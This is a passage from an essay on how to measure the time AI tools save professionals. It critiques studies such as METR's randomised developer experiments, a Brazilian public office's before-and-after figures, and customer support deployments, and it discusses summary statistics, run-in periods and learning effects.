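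Studies of professionals doing their normal jobs are probably the best guide to adjudicators. In Tanzania, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients for *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* and found that the quality of clinicians' care rose by 13 percentage points when the research team arrived. A later Tanzanian study, *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* by Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), found a much smaller difference. They stationed an interviewer outside each of 18 clinics two days a week, varying the days, and compared the clinics' own records from days with and without the interviewer. All three measures of malaria care were slightly better on interview days, but each difference could have been chance. Staff knew they were in a trial on the other days too, so the comparison measures only the effect of having an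 interviewer at the door.

Observation can affect speed too. *The Hawthorne effect in direct observation research with physicians and patients* (Goodwin, Stange and colleagues, 2017) found that when nurses watched 138 American family doctors, visits lasted about a minute longer on the first day of observation than on the second. If adjudicators also slow down when someone is timing them, a comparison with past times will make a new tool look worse than it is. A control group under the same observation largely avoids this problem.

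### A Brazilian office before and after AI

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports on an office that handles disciplinary cases for the health department of Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a course in using free AI chatbots and began using them to help draft documents. The office's average "processing time" fell 18.2%, from 17.92 days in 2023 to 14.66 days in 2024, but the study had no control group.

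This figure counts every hour from when the office receives a case until it closes the case, including nights, weekends and time in a queue, so it is not processing time in the sense used for the other studies. Suppose a case needs four hours of work and spends 17.92 days, or 430 hours, in the office. If AI halves the work and the wait stays the same, the total falls by two hours, or less than 0.5%. Nearly all of a 3.26-day fall must therefore come from shorter waits.

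AI could still be responsible, because staff who finish each case sooner can start the next one sooner and shorten the queue. But queues also shrink when fewer cases arrive, and the office processed 9.8% fewer cases in 2024. In the simplest model in queueing theory, one worker handles cases that arrive at random, and a case's average time in the office, in months, is 1 ÷ (cases the worker can finish in a month − cases that arrive in a month). If the worker can finish 100 cases a month and 95 arrive, each case spends an average of a fifth of a month, or 6 days, in the office. If arrivals drop by a tenth, to about 86, the average falls to about 2 days, although the worker is no faster. A real office is more complicated, but when it is close to capacity, a modest drop in caseload can easily cut waits by 18%.

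Gomes also became head of the advisory team that does this work and reorganised its workflow. Gomes acknowledges that the effects of these changes cannot be fully separated from those of the AI method. A decree had created the team only at the end of October 2023. In August 2023, delays elsewhere had left the office with a batch of urgent cases to finish before a legal deadline, and staff worked on their days off to meet it. If other cases waited in the meantime, 2023 was an unusually slow year, and some improvement in 2024 was likely even without AI. There is no 2022 figure to show whether times were already falling.

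Gomes also treats all of 2024 as the year with AI, although the government's training school didn't approve the course until 22 July. Monthly figures would show whether cases began to move faster before or after the staff took the course.

Requests for information went from 22.81 days to 1.38, and enforcement of decisions from 17.82 to 0.81. Quicker drafting seems unlikely to explain such large falls, which look more like the result of a change in how the office routes or closes cases.

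Gomes also calculates that the office gained enough capacity for 352 more cases a year. He multiplies the 3.26 days saved per case by 1,581 cases to get about 5,155 days, then divides by 14.66 days per case. This treats each day a case spends in the office as a day of someone's work. But the annual totals imply that about 86 cases were open on a typical day in 2023, and most of them must have been waiting, so shortening the wait by a day doesn't free a day of staff time. The office processed 171 fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, and produced 9.3% fewer of its three main kinds of document.

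The best evidence for Gomes comes from a second government office, which adopted the same method in 2025. Its average time fell from 34 days to 17 while its caseload rose by 31%, so a shrinking caseload can't explain the drop. Gomes argues that a fluke is unlikely to happen twice, which is fair. But Gomes designed the method, taught the course and took charge of both offices, so the improvements could also come from a new manager reorganising the work. The second office also started from a low point. It issued 82 technical reports in 2023, 66 in 2024 and 122 in 2025, so its 2025 output was 85% higher than in 2024 but 49% higher than in 2023.

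*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that organisational changes and unusually motivated AI users can produce this kind of improvement even if the AI has no effect. Either Brazilian office could have checked for this by training a randomly chosen half of its staff a few months before the rest and logging everyone's working minutes on each case. The untrained half would have had the same manager, workflow and caseload as the trained half.

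## METR's developer experiments and the refusal to work without AI

An experimenter who can't divide the staff into two groups can instead randomise which tasks they may use AI for. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has done this twice with software developers. In the first experiment, in early 2025, the developers worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster. In the second, which began that August, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR judged the results unreliable.

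### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

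The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
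| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

The measured slowdown applies to AI tools that are now long out of date, and to developers who knew their projects extremely well. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it had written. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

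### Randomising tasks instead of periods

Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI mixes the two conditions throughout the study, unlike a crossover design, so practice and fatigue should affect both about equally.

Nobody can fix the same bug twice, so the experiment had to compare different tasks with and without AI. This made the results noisier, because some bugs are much harder than others. Becker and colleagues reduced the noise by adjusting for the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI, which were far from perfect but a useful guide to difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Without the adjustment, AI would have appeared to add 34% to the time instead of 19%.

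Mixing the conditions does not remove carryover. About half the tasks in each condition follow a task in the other, so if the carryover from AI-assisted to unaided tasks differs from the carryover in the other direction, the estimate is biased by half the difference, as in a two-period crossover. With mixing, however, each developer does some unaided tasks after using AI and others after working unaided, so a researcher can estimate the carryover from AI by comparing the same developer's results on both.

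That comparison requires tasks to be done in random order, but Becker and colleagues let developers choose the order after the coin flips. A developer who saved the AI tasks for the evening, when tired, would have made AI look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

Developers had to define each task before the coin flip, so having AI couldn't lead them to split a job into smaller pieces, but they could still do a more thorough job with it. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code may do no more than shorter code. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had slowed people down only because they took on more.

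The coin flip only determined whether developers were allowed to use AI. In about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks that the researchers checked on video, the developer never prompted an AI model. Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed it was slowing them down, so the slowdown suggests that they did not notice. Several also said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive, an effect of unblinding that would make AI look slower than in ordinary work.

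### Experience with the tool

Most of the developers had spent tens or hundreds of hours with AI chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. If they were still learning to use Cursor, the slowdown might have been temporary. Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways.

Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The researchers also grouped tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor use so far, and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

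One developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that expertise might take longer to develop. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that their records understated the developer's experience. This developer had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study and had been slower with AI. Adding this developer's tasks to the over-50-hour group moves the estimate from a 25% time saving to roughly zero.

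The evidence on long experience therefore comes from two people who had opposite results. Becker and colleagues also point out that an apparent gain from experience could arise because someone who relies on AI for months may get worse at working without it. The gap between the conditions would then grow even if that person's work with AI had not improved.

### Minutes on a clock and guesses about time saved

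The developers wrote down how many minutes they spent on each task, including any fixes after another developer reviewed the work. They usually recorded their screens too, so Becker and colleagues could check the figures. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' notes and 25% based on video length.

The same developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points when they estimated AI's overall effect. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but on average it had raised it to 119. Estimating time saved is harder than recording minutes from a clock because it requires imagining how long the work would have taken without AI. The genetics readers' time estimates were more like estimates of time saved than clock records.

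*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of where such estimates go wrong. Its three experiments involved 2,691 people and short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take and others were timed doing them.

| | Predicted seconds | Measured seconds |
|---|---|---|
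| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With an AI chatbot | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted fairly well how long the tasks would take without the chatbot, but they expected the chatbot to be about twice as fast as it was. Writing the request alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. The measured time saving could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and on the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot added 10 seconds.

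Using the chatbot made people worse at judging when to use it. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to agree that working alone would be faster. The developers' beliefs had likewise barely changed after weeks of work with AI. However, tasks that take a minute or two are very different from professional casework, and a 49-second delay matters much less in a two-hour job.

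Newer tools have not made self-reports easier to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, yet hardly need it.

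Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey records what some keen AI users believed in early 2026 and is weak evidence of how many hours they saved.

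### Developers who would not go without

METR started its second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools and lower pay. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described what had gone wrong. By then METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first experiment.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
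|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. The change since the first experiment is a little clearer. Time with AI fell from 1.19 to 0.82 times the unaided time, a drop of 31%, and the published intervals imply a range of very roughly 5% to 50% for that drop. But this calculation treats the two experiments as independent, and six of the original 16 developers did not return. If AI had slowed those six the most, part of the improvement would reflect their absence.

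METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks it helped most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

A growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR was paying them to work on projects of their own choosing. Some refused to join, so the experiment tended to miss the developers who expected the most from AI.

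Developers who did join still chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided. AI helps a little with eight of them and a great deal with the other two.

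| | Unaided | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 480 minutes | 432 minutes | 10% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 80% |
| All ten | 600 minutes | 456 minutes | 24% |

If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 10%, although the saving on all the work is 24%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer withholds the other tasks before the coin flip. The 10% is a fair estimate for the submitted tasks, but it excludes the tasks where AI helps most.

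This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks suit AI, and their forecasts in the first experiment were badly wrong on average. But they did have some idea of where AI would help most, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected a saving of at least a third. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second experiment, also estimates a larger speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially (12%) than overall (6%). So withholding tasks probably did shrink METR's estimate, but by an unknown amount, because nobody timed the missing tasks.

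Some developers submitted tasks and then left them unfinished if the coin flip assigned them to work without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This biases the results more than withholding tasks does, because it happens after the coin flip and makes the completed tasks differ between the two conditions. Suppose half the tasks take 30 minutes unaided and half take 90, and AI cuts the time for every task by a third. The average should fall from 60 minutes to 40. If developers abandon the 90-minute tasks whenever they can't use AI, the unaided average drops to 30 minutes, and AI appears to make the work take a third longer. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first experiment, would correct part of this error.

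METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. That seems likely, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using the participation figures alone.

Analysts in a claims office or a security team rarely choose their own cases, so their employer could stop them from withholding cases by randomising each one as it arrives. It would be harder to stop analysts from declining to take part, or from putting less effort into the cases they have to do without AI.

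### Timing people who run several agents

By late 2025, many developers were using *agents*, AI programs that can work on a task for some time without supervision, so some found their times hard to report. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, does something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The developer could reasonably record 20 minutes or 60. If the task would have taken 50 minutes without AI, then AI saved 30 minutes by the first count and added 10 by the second.

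The processing time is 20 minutes under the definition used for the other studies. But an experiment may not record the benefit if developers must finish one task before starting the next, because they can't work on anything else during those 40 minutes.

METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem by studying 5,305 transcripts of ordinary work that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model read the transcripts and estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time each person actually spent gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

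The METR researcher who did this analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The AI model usually gave longer times than people did when both estimated the same work, and some of the work would never have been done without AI. Several staff members estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts. As in a survey, the unaided times are estimated rather than measured, but here an AI model makes the estimates.

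### One data set, several headlines

Even with perfect records, a researcher has to decide how to combine results from tasks of different lengths into one number. Suppose a short task takes 20 minutes unaided and 40 with AI, and a long one takes 180 minutes unaided and 90 with AI. Researchers commonly summarise such results in one of three ways.

| Summary | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
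| Mean of ratios | (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | AI adds 25% |
| Geometric mean ratio | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | AI makes no difference |
| Ratio of means | 65 ÷ 100 = 0.65 | AI saves 35% |

The *mean of ratios* averages the proportional change in each task's time. It gives a lot of weight to slowdowns, since a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. In the *geometric mean ratio*, a task that takes twice as long cancels out one that takes half as long, regardless of their length. The *ratio of means* compares the average time with AI to the average time without it, so long tasks count for more. An employer who pays by the hour will usually want the ratio of means.

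In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Lijo applied two of these summaries to METR's published data from the first experiment. Lijo could not compute the mean of ratios because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

| | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | +18.8% | +23.0% |
| Ratio of means | +24.0% | +33.7% |

The top left figure is METR's headline 19%. The unadjusted figures are higher because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder, so the adjusted figures are better estimates. The 18.8% and 24.0% figures are both correct, but they measure slightly different things.

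In the invented example, the summaries differ because AI speeds up the long task and slows down the short one. Lijo found little sign of this pattern in METR's data, where the times with AI were instead more spread out. Suppose two tasks would each take 60 minutes without AI, and with AI one takes 30 and the other 120. The geometric mean is still 60 minutes, but the ordinary mean rises by 25% to 75.

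Becker and colleagues wanted to measure the ratio of mean completion times with and without AI, but their method averages the logarithms of the times, as the ratio of geometric means does. The two ratios agree if the unexplained variation in times is the same with and without AI. It was about a tenth larger with AI, which is enough to raise the estimated slowdown from 18.8% to roughly 23%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 16 developers, which is large enough that whether the confidence interval excludes zero depends on the statistical method used.

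The gap reverses in the second experiment, where the time saving for returning developers is 18% by the geometric mean ratio and 25% by the ratio of means.

These averages don't show how often AI helped. Suppose half of all tasks take 40 minutes without AI and half take 80, while with AI half take 50 and half take 90. AI might add 10 minutes to every task, in which case it never helps. Or the 40-minute tasks might take 90 minutes with AI and the 80-minute tasks might take 50, in which case it helps half the time. An experiment that times each task only once can't distinguish these cases, because no task is timed both with and without AI.

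Lijo calculated from METR's first experiment that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The 19% average slowdown is therefore compatible with AI having saved time on most of them.

### Comparing one AI with another

METR has considered several replacements for its original design. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, so that developers go without AI only briefly. It could also assign each developer to one condition for the whole study. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the study would be comparing different people with each other.

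METR avoided the refusals in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), by letting everyone use AI. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the earlier Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

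Because the pilot used one fixed task, participants could not withhold the work that suited AI best. It also tested much newer AI than either of the earlier experiments, but it covered only a single research task and had no group working without AI. The pilot therefore did not measure how much faster people worked with Opus 4.6 than alone. If Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as working alone.

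METR also assessed a whole company's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal records, most of which Anthropic would not let it publish. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. This estimate can't be converted into minutes saved per task, because a company's progress also depends on which tasks its staff choose and how much computing power they have.

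## Speed gains over repeated sessions

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between an afternoon and a few months, but an employer that buys an AI tool may use it for years. The time saved in the first week can grow as people learn to use the tool, or shrink as their enthusiasm fades. For most decisions, the useful figure is the stabilised gain, which is the time saved once these changes have levelled off.

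### Why the saving changes

Four processes can change the measured saving, and several may operate at once.

| Process | Time without AI | Time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty fades | No change | Usually rises | Usually shrinks |
| People learn the tool | No change | Falls | Grows |
| People get practice at the task | Falls | Falls | Depends on how much each time falls |
| People check the AI's work less | No change | Falls | Grows |

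Novelty usually makes a tool seem more helpful than it is. People may work with more energy because the tool is new, or trust it too readily because they haven't yet seen it fail. But novelty can also slow them down if they spend the first few days trying out features they don't need, in which case the tool saves more time as the novelty fades.

If practice shortens unaided and assisted times by the same proportion, the percentage of time saved with AI stays the same. If practice instead takes 4 minutes off both a 40-minute unaided case and a 30-minute assisted one, the saving stays at 10 minutes but rises from 25% to 28% of the unaided time.

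Less checking is the hardest of the four to recognise, because it shortens task times just as learning the tool does. Tang and Carson's two analysts spent about 7 of their 19 assisted minutes verifying the AI's sources. If they had gradually stopped verifying them, their assisted time would have fallen to about 12 minutes and the time saving would have risen from 58% to 74%, without any improvement in their skill.

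To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test whether analysts still catch the AI's mistakes late in the study, because a late speed-up is an improvement only if they still catch the ones that matter. One way is to plant mistakes, as Bono did, in the last weeks as well as the first.

### A six-week example

Suppose a team does some cases with AI and some without it in each of six weeks, and the cases are equally hard throughout.

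| Week | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 16 (40%) |
| 2 | 39 | 27 | 12 (31%) |
| 3 to 6 (each week) | 38 | 30 | 8 (21%) |
| Average of all six | 38.5 | 28.5 | 10 (26%) |

Practice made the analysts 2 minutes faster without the AI, but they became 6 minutes slower with it, which halved the time the AI saved. They may have slowed down because the novelty wore off, or because they had found mistakes and begun to check more carefully.

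A researcher who stopped after one week would report a time saving of 40%. Pooling all six weeks gives 26%, which is the correct average for those weeks but too high for any week after the second. The pooled figure also depends on how long the study runs. With the same pattern, a two-week study would report 35% and a twelve-week study 24%. The best forecast for week seven is the stabilised time saving of 21%.

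Employers often time unaided work only once, before they introduce a tool. Here that baseline would be 40 minutes, so the 30 minutes in week six would look like a saving of 25%. That overstates the AI's effect by 4 percentage points, because practice alone would have cut the unaided time to 38 minutes. The error would be much larger if practice had cut it to 32 minutes. The AI would then be saving only 2 minutes (6%), but the saving measured from the old baseline would still be 25%.

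Analysts therefore need to keep doing some cases without the AI until the end of the study. They may dislike this, as METR's developers did, but the unaided share can be fairly small. If a team does 100 cases a week, cutting the unaided cases from 50 to 20 widens the margin of error on the estimated time saved that week by only a quarter.

### How to tell when the saving has settled

A researcher can estimate how the saving changes with a regression like this one:

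- log of minutes = analyst's usual speed + *a* × AI + *b* × week + *c* × (AI × week)

"AI" is 1 for cases done with the tool and 0 for the others. The coefficient *b* measures the weekly effect of practice on unaided work, and *c*, the condition-by-session term, measures how much the AI's effect changes each week. The percentage saving is constant if *c* is zero and shrinks over time if *c* is positive.

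This model assumes a steady trend, so it fits poorly when the saving changes quickly and then levels off. In the six-week example, the best straight line through the weekly savings falls by about 1.5 minutes a week. If extended, the line would reach zero soon after week ten, even though the saving has not changed since week three.

The usual remedy is a *run-in*, an initial stretch that the researcher leaves out of the main estimate. The researcher should fix its length before seeing any results. In the example, the saving is 26% with no run-in, 23% with a run-in of one week, and 21% with two, so anyone who wants a large figure has a reason to prefer a short run-in. If some analysts use the tool much more than others, it makes more sense to set the run-in by cases (such as each person's first 20 with the tool) than by weeks. The run-in results are still worth publishing, because new users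 will go through the same stage.

The researcher then estimates the trend in the remaining weeks. Researchers often mistake the lack of a statistically significant trend for proof that the saving is stable.

Suppose ten analysts each do five cases a week in each condition, and each analyst's times vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The standard error of the team's average saving in one week is then 2 minutes, and the standard error of the trend in that saving over weeks three to six is about 0.9 minutes a week. If the observed trend is zero, its 95% confidence interval still runs from a decline of 1.75 minutes a week to an increase of 1.75. That range includes declines fast enough to eliminate an 8-minute saving in less than five weeks.

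A small study will rarely find a significant trend, because its interval for the trend is so wide. A better rule is to decide beforehand how much drift would be too small to matter, such as half a minute a week, and to call the saving stable only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With ten weeks of data after the run-in instead of four, the interval would narrow to about 0.43 minutes a week either way. To get the same precision in four weeks, the team would need about 16 times as many cases each week. These figures assume that everyone's saving follows the same trend, and the interval would be wider if it didn't.

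Researchers also need to mix easy and hard cases across the sessions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six British crime analysts use a tool that ranks past offences by how likely they are to be the work of the same offender. All six took longer over the first session than the second. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to a case in the first session with more behaviour to analyse, but learning could also explain it, because everyone had the same cases in the same order. Giving different analysts different starting cases could have separated the effects of learning and difficulty.

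### Ratings over days and weeks

There is little research on how the gains from AI change with use, and much of it records people's opinions instead of their time.

*It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 evaluators who watched videos of people using unfamiliar products and listed the problems they had. In each of five sessions over three weeks, every evaluator analysed one video alone, one with a good AI assistant and one with a deliberately weaker assistant, and the researchers balanced the order. The assistants suggested problems as the video played, and the evaluator could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

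The evaluators rated the assistants' efficiency and trustworthiness highly in the first session, lower in the second, and highly again from the third on. They ignored 8% of suggestions in the first session and between 13% and 18% in each of the next three. One evaluator recalled being very impressed at first but becoming more critical after noticing mistakes.

The evaluators at first rated the two assistants as about equally expert, so a one-session study would not have detected the difference between them. Stopping after two sessions would have suggested that people were starting to like the assistants less.

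The evaluators also changed how they worked. In the early sessions some of them watched a video twice, but by the fourth session nobody did. They dropped this habit in the unaided condition too, so practice at the task probably explains much of the change. From the third session, evaluators began to let the video run without pausing and deal with each suggestion as it came up. This was possible only with an assistant, and 11 of the 12 did it at least once.

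Some of the later efficiency may therefore have come from less checking. Evaluators sped up the videos when they had the better assistant, and said they no longer double-checked its suggestions, although they still checked the weaker one's. It was sensible to check the weaker assistant more, but the better one had found only 76% of the problems that the researchers identified themselves, so anyone who relied on it completely would have missed about a quarter of them.

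The evaluators listed more problems per video in the last session than in the third (7.5 versus 6.3). Accepting every suggestion also makes the list longer, so the increase doesn't show that they were still checking carefully. Kuang and colleagues report efficiency as a rating out of five, not in minutes, so the size of any time saving is unknown.

In *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), 12 people used an AI system to write short social media posts introducing a scientific topic. Each person wrote ten posts in ten sessions over three weeks. Users became familiar with the system after 4.27 sessions on average, and they rated it 12.1% more useful after that point than before.

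Ratings rose over time, though novelty alone would have pushed them down. Most of the increase came from one feature that let users edit the instructions the system sent to the AI model, so they had probably learned to adapt it to their needs. But the study cannot show whether anyone wrote faster, because everyone used the AI in every session and the main results are ratings.

Familiarisation took about four sessions in this study, while the evaluators' ratings recovered by their third. Sessions are a poor unit for comparing the two because the writers' lasted about 20 minutes and the evaluators' about 90. The writers needed roughly an hour and a half of use, and the evaluators' ratings recovered after about three hours of work, a third of it without an assistant. A run-in rule taken from another study should therefore use hours or cases rather than sessions.

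In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal to use an AI assistant for five working days and to rate each day whether it had saved them time. The average rating was 4.26 out of 5 on the first day and 4.33 on the fifth, and a test across the five days found no statistically significant change (p = 0.657).

This is very weak evidence that the benefit was stable. The test used only the ten people who filled in the diary on all five days. If the difference between a person's ratings on two days has a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is about 0.7 points either way. The test could therefore easily miss a fall from 4.3 to 3.6.

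The number of people filling in the diary fell from 27 to 12. If those who found the assistant least useful stopped first, the daily average could hold steady while individual ratings fell. Corga da Silva and colleagues, who all have ties to the company that makes the assistant, acknowledge that they can't rule out a novelty effect over a longer period. They also had no comparison group and didn't time anyone's work.

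### A gap that mostly closed after four tasks

Herr, Nelson and colleagues (2020) measured time in *Design Principles Developed Through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods*, but they compared two versions of an ordinary computer alert, not work with and without AI. The alerts warn doctors that a patient's genes make a drug unsuitable or call for a different dose. Twelve clinicians each worked through 12 simulated cases with the old alerts and 12 with a new design. Half started with the old version and half with the new, and they switched without a washout period.

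In screen recordings, the 11 clinicians with usable timings averaged 61 seconds per case with the old alerts and 40 with the new ones. Most of that difference came from the first few cases.

| Cases before the switch | Old alerts | New alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 118 seconds | 41 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Next four | 64 seconds | 50 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Last four | 49 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |

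After the switch, clinicians averaged 42 seconds with the old alerts and 39 with the new ones. Herr and colleagues conclude that clinicians had to learn to use the old alerts, which took them up to about four cases, but could use the new ones without learning.

The early gap is large and clear, but the evidence that it then disappeared is weaker. In the last four cases before the switch, the new alerts still saved 19 of 49 seconds (39%). Neither that gap nor the 3-second gap after the switch was statistically significant, but with only five or six clinicians in each group, a real 39% saving could easily miss significance. Carryover may also have hidden part of the difference after the switch. By then, both groups had worked through 12 very similar cases, so what they had learned from the new alerts may have helped them with the old ones.

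The stabilised gain may also be the wrong figure for these alerts, because doctors see them so rarely that many may never get past the learning stage. Herr and colleagues argue that the slow early times are closer to real use. A security analyst who triages 50 alerts a day will get through the first four cases on the first morning, so the later figures matter much more to them.

### Support agents over several months

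The best longer-term evidence on measured time comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. From late 2020, the company gradually gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The study compared how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with how work changed among agents who did not have it at the time, and adjusted for each agent's time in the job.

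Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the assistant. The average chat, previously 43 minutes long, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents could also handle more chats at once. The gain in problems resolved appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same. There is little data beyond five months.

A pure novelty effect would probably have faded over that time. The assistant is very old by current standards, though, so the fact that the gain lasted is more informative than its size.

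Agents followed the suggestions more often over time. Those with more than a year's experience began by following 30% of suggestions and newer staff 37%, but the two groups had converged by the fifth month. Agents may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have stopped thinking so hard about their own replies. On average, neither the share of problems solved nor customer satisfaction changed much, which favours the first explanation.

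The most skilled agents may be an exception. They also followed more suggestions over time, but their scores on both quality measures fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones.

The assistant sometimes broke down, so the researchers could see what agents had learned from it. One month after getting the assistant, agents who lost it during a breakdown were not much faster than before they first used it. After three months, they were clearly faster even without it. These estimates are noisy, and chats during breakdowns may have been unusual in other ways. Still, the improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

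Learning from the AI complicates a long within-subject study because it also makes analysts faster when they work without it. Suppose a case takes 40 minutes without AI and 30 with it. After three months, the analysts have learned enough from the AI to finish in 34 minutes without it, while their assisted time is still 30. The saving has shrunk from 10 minutes to 4 compared with their own unaided work, but it is still 10 compared with colleagues who never had the AI and still take 40.

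Both figures are correct. The employer would lose 4 minutes by switching the AI off, while the 10 minutes also include time analysts save because of what the AI has taught them. Becker and colleagues warned that the opposite can happen, where people who rely on AI lose some of their skill and the saving appears to grow. Comparison with a small group that never gets the tool would show whether analysts are gaining or losing skill.

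A group working without AI also shows how much people improve through practice alone. New support agents without the assistant went from resolving about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included that 39% improvement in the AI's measured effect.

### When output rises and then falls back

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that the early speed gain did not last. The study compared 806 open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor used in METR's first experiment, with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

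In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more *commits* (saved sets of changes). The number of commits was still 14.5% higher in the second month, but neither measure showed a clear gain after that.

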